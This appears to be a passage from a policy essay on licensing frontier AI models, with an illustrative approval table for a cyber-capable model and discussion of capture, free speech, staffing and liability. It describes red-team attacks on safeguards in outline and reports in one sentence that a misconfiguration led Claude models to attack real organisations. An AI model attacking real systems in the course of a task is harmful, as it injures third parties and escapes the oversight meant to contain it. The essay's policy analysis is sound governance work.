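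| ARI's plan | A safety framework that meets federal standards | Examinations and quarterly disclosures | No | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |

### An illustrative approval

The table below illustrates the terms a regulator might set when approving a hosted model with strong cyber ability on 1 March 2027. It is not anyone's proposal, and the numbers are only examples. Each term responds to something that went wrong in an older regime.

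| Term | Illustrative rule | The earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Outside testers get six weeks with the model, with its safeguards on and off. The regulator publishes the pass marks first. | FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine without a set minimum of evidence |
| Permitted users | 200 vetted organisations that defend software. More users, new tools or retraining need fresh approval. | Doctors could prescribe hydroxychloroquine outside the authorization's limits |
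| Attack study | Paid outside teams attack the safeguards for 90 days. The report is due on 30 June 2027. | EPA registered clothianidin before it had seen a plan for the hive study |
| Comparison study | Novices attack a practice network with or without the model. Recruitment starts before approval, and the report is due on 30 September 2027. | No confirmatory trial of Folotyn was under way when FDA approved it, and one is now due 21 years later |
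| Incident reporting | The developer searches its logs every week and reports serious incidents within 72 hours. The regulator can read the logs. | California's DMV learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a woman |
| Expiry | Permission ends on 31 December 2027. The regulator can extend it once, by 60 days, if only the analysis is unfinished. | The Palisades reactor ran for 20 years on an 18-month licence |
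| Triggers for restriction | Specified events restrict the model at once, and a hearing follows within 21 days. | Makena stayed on sale for 30 months while its maker contested withdrawal |

The comparison study would test the version the developer hopes to release to the public. It would randomly assign 200 people with basic security training to either that model or the tools they can already get, and count how many in each group break into the network. Before the study began, an inspector would confirm that the network had no connection to the internet, since a misconfiguration led Claude models to attack real organisations. The regulator would also state in advance what would invalidate the study, which EPA failed to do with the canola fields.

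With 100 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 25%, but less than a 20% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. The regulator should therefore not accept "no significant difference" as a pass, because the smallest studies would pass most easily. It could instead require the developer to rule out a rise of more than 10 percentage points. If 10 people in each group succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −8 to +8 points, so the model would pass.

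Three events would trigger restrictions on the model before its expiry date. If someone found a way past the safeguards that gave attackers more help than existing tools do, the developer would have to disable the affected function within a day. If a study was late, the developer could not add users. If the developer gave the regulator a misleading report, the regulator could suspend the model. The comparison with existing tools matters because Anthropic and the government disagreed about it when Fable 5 was suspended, and there was no published rule for settling the disagreement.

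The developer could apply for a wider release if it passed both studies, but if it failed either, its permission would end in December. The approval would address only misuse by customers. Internal use would need separate rules, which the FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan at least attempt to provide.

### Capture and political misuse

Companies that help design their own regulation may design it to suit themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. He accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doesn't think the industry can restrain itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that bank examiners, Amodei's model for outside evaluators, have influence only because the government backs them with serious penalties. Amodei's November proposals partly address this objection,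 since they would let the government block training.

Supporters of these laws can also reply that the rules apply only to very large developers, which is a good answer to the fear that licensing would shut out start-ups. That reply doesn't address the risk that auditors will depend on the companies they audit, which Sexton raises about IVOs. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random in important cases. ARI would start with government examiners and admit private auditors only once enough of them qualified.

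An agency that can block models could do so to punish a company the White House dislikes. To guard against this, the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to state what would end an order and, at a hearing, to show the developer the information behind it. The bill would also be the only legal means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent another shutdown by export-control letter, unless officials gave a different reason.

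Courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days, well within the 45 days a provisional order can last, so a similar suspension could begin and end without a judge examining the evidence. ARI's 72-hour limit is much better protection. It would require the government to organise its evidence quickly, but officials who consider a danger imminent should already have some.

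### Free speech and foreign competitors

American courts are suspicious of any rule that requires a licence to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films in advance only if the censor went to court promptly and carried the burden of proof. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring licences to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

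A developer could argue that publishing a model's weights is like publishing source code. The argument is weaker for a hosted agent that breaks into a computer, because a law against that restricts what the agent does rather than an opinion. The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere. The quick court review in ARI's proposal resembles what the Supreme Court required in *Freedman*, but the FRONTIER Act's 45-day order is harder to reconcile with that requirement.

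Foreign developers could overtake American ones that have to wait for permission. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A complete 90-day halt would use up a quarter to a half of that, but his proposed wait restricts only one use of a new model and would reduce the lead much less. He also wants tighter export controls on chips to preserve the lead.

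Neither reply deals with foreign models whose weights anyone can download, because an American regulator can't recall the copies. Licensing would still reduce the risk from the most capable models while American companies lead. For the remaining risk, Anthropic's framework recommends investing in defences against biological and cyber attacks, wherever the model used in them comes from.

### Staff and unearned credibility

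An agency with too few experts might approve whatever it received, take years to decide or lose track of studies, as EPA did with pesticides. Sexton wants to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, warns that a list of obligations can hide the steps that have to come first. The FRONTIER Act has this problem in part. The IVOs, which would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, can't start until the Commerce Department has written rules and found organisations fit to license. The Act also requires a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and that auditor needs no licence.

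The small number of developers makes the task more manageable. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took about 28 weeks of one person's time. Repeating it twice a year at four developers would take about five full-time staff. That study focused on how much AI was speeding up research, so a full review would need many more people, but probably dozens rather than the thousands who examine banks. They could still be hard to hire because AI companies want the same experts.

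A conditional approval might also persuade people that a model is safer than anyone has shown. Doctors kept prescribing some cancer drugs after their confirmatory trials had failed, and customers may give even less weight to a missing study of an AI model. Supporters can reply that a public release already suggests the developer considers the model safe, and that an official notice could at least list what remains unproved. The notice would help most if it listed the missing studies and the date the approval expires, and if the developer could not advertise the approval as proof of safety.

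*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability, and Mowshowitz agrees. But the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone. An IVO that carelessly vouched for a dangerous model could lose its licence but would not have to compensate the victims.
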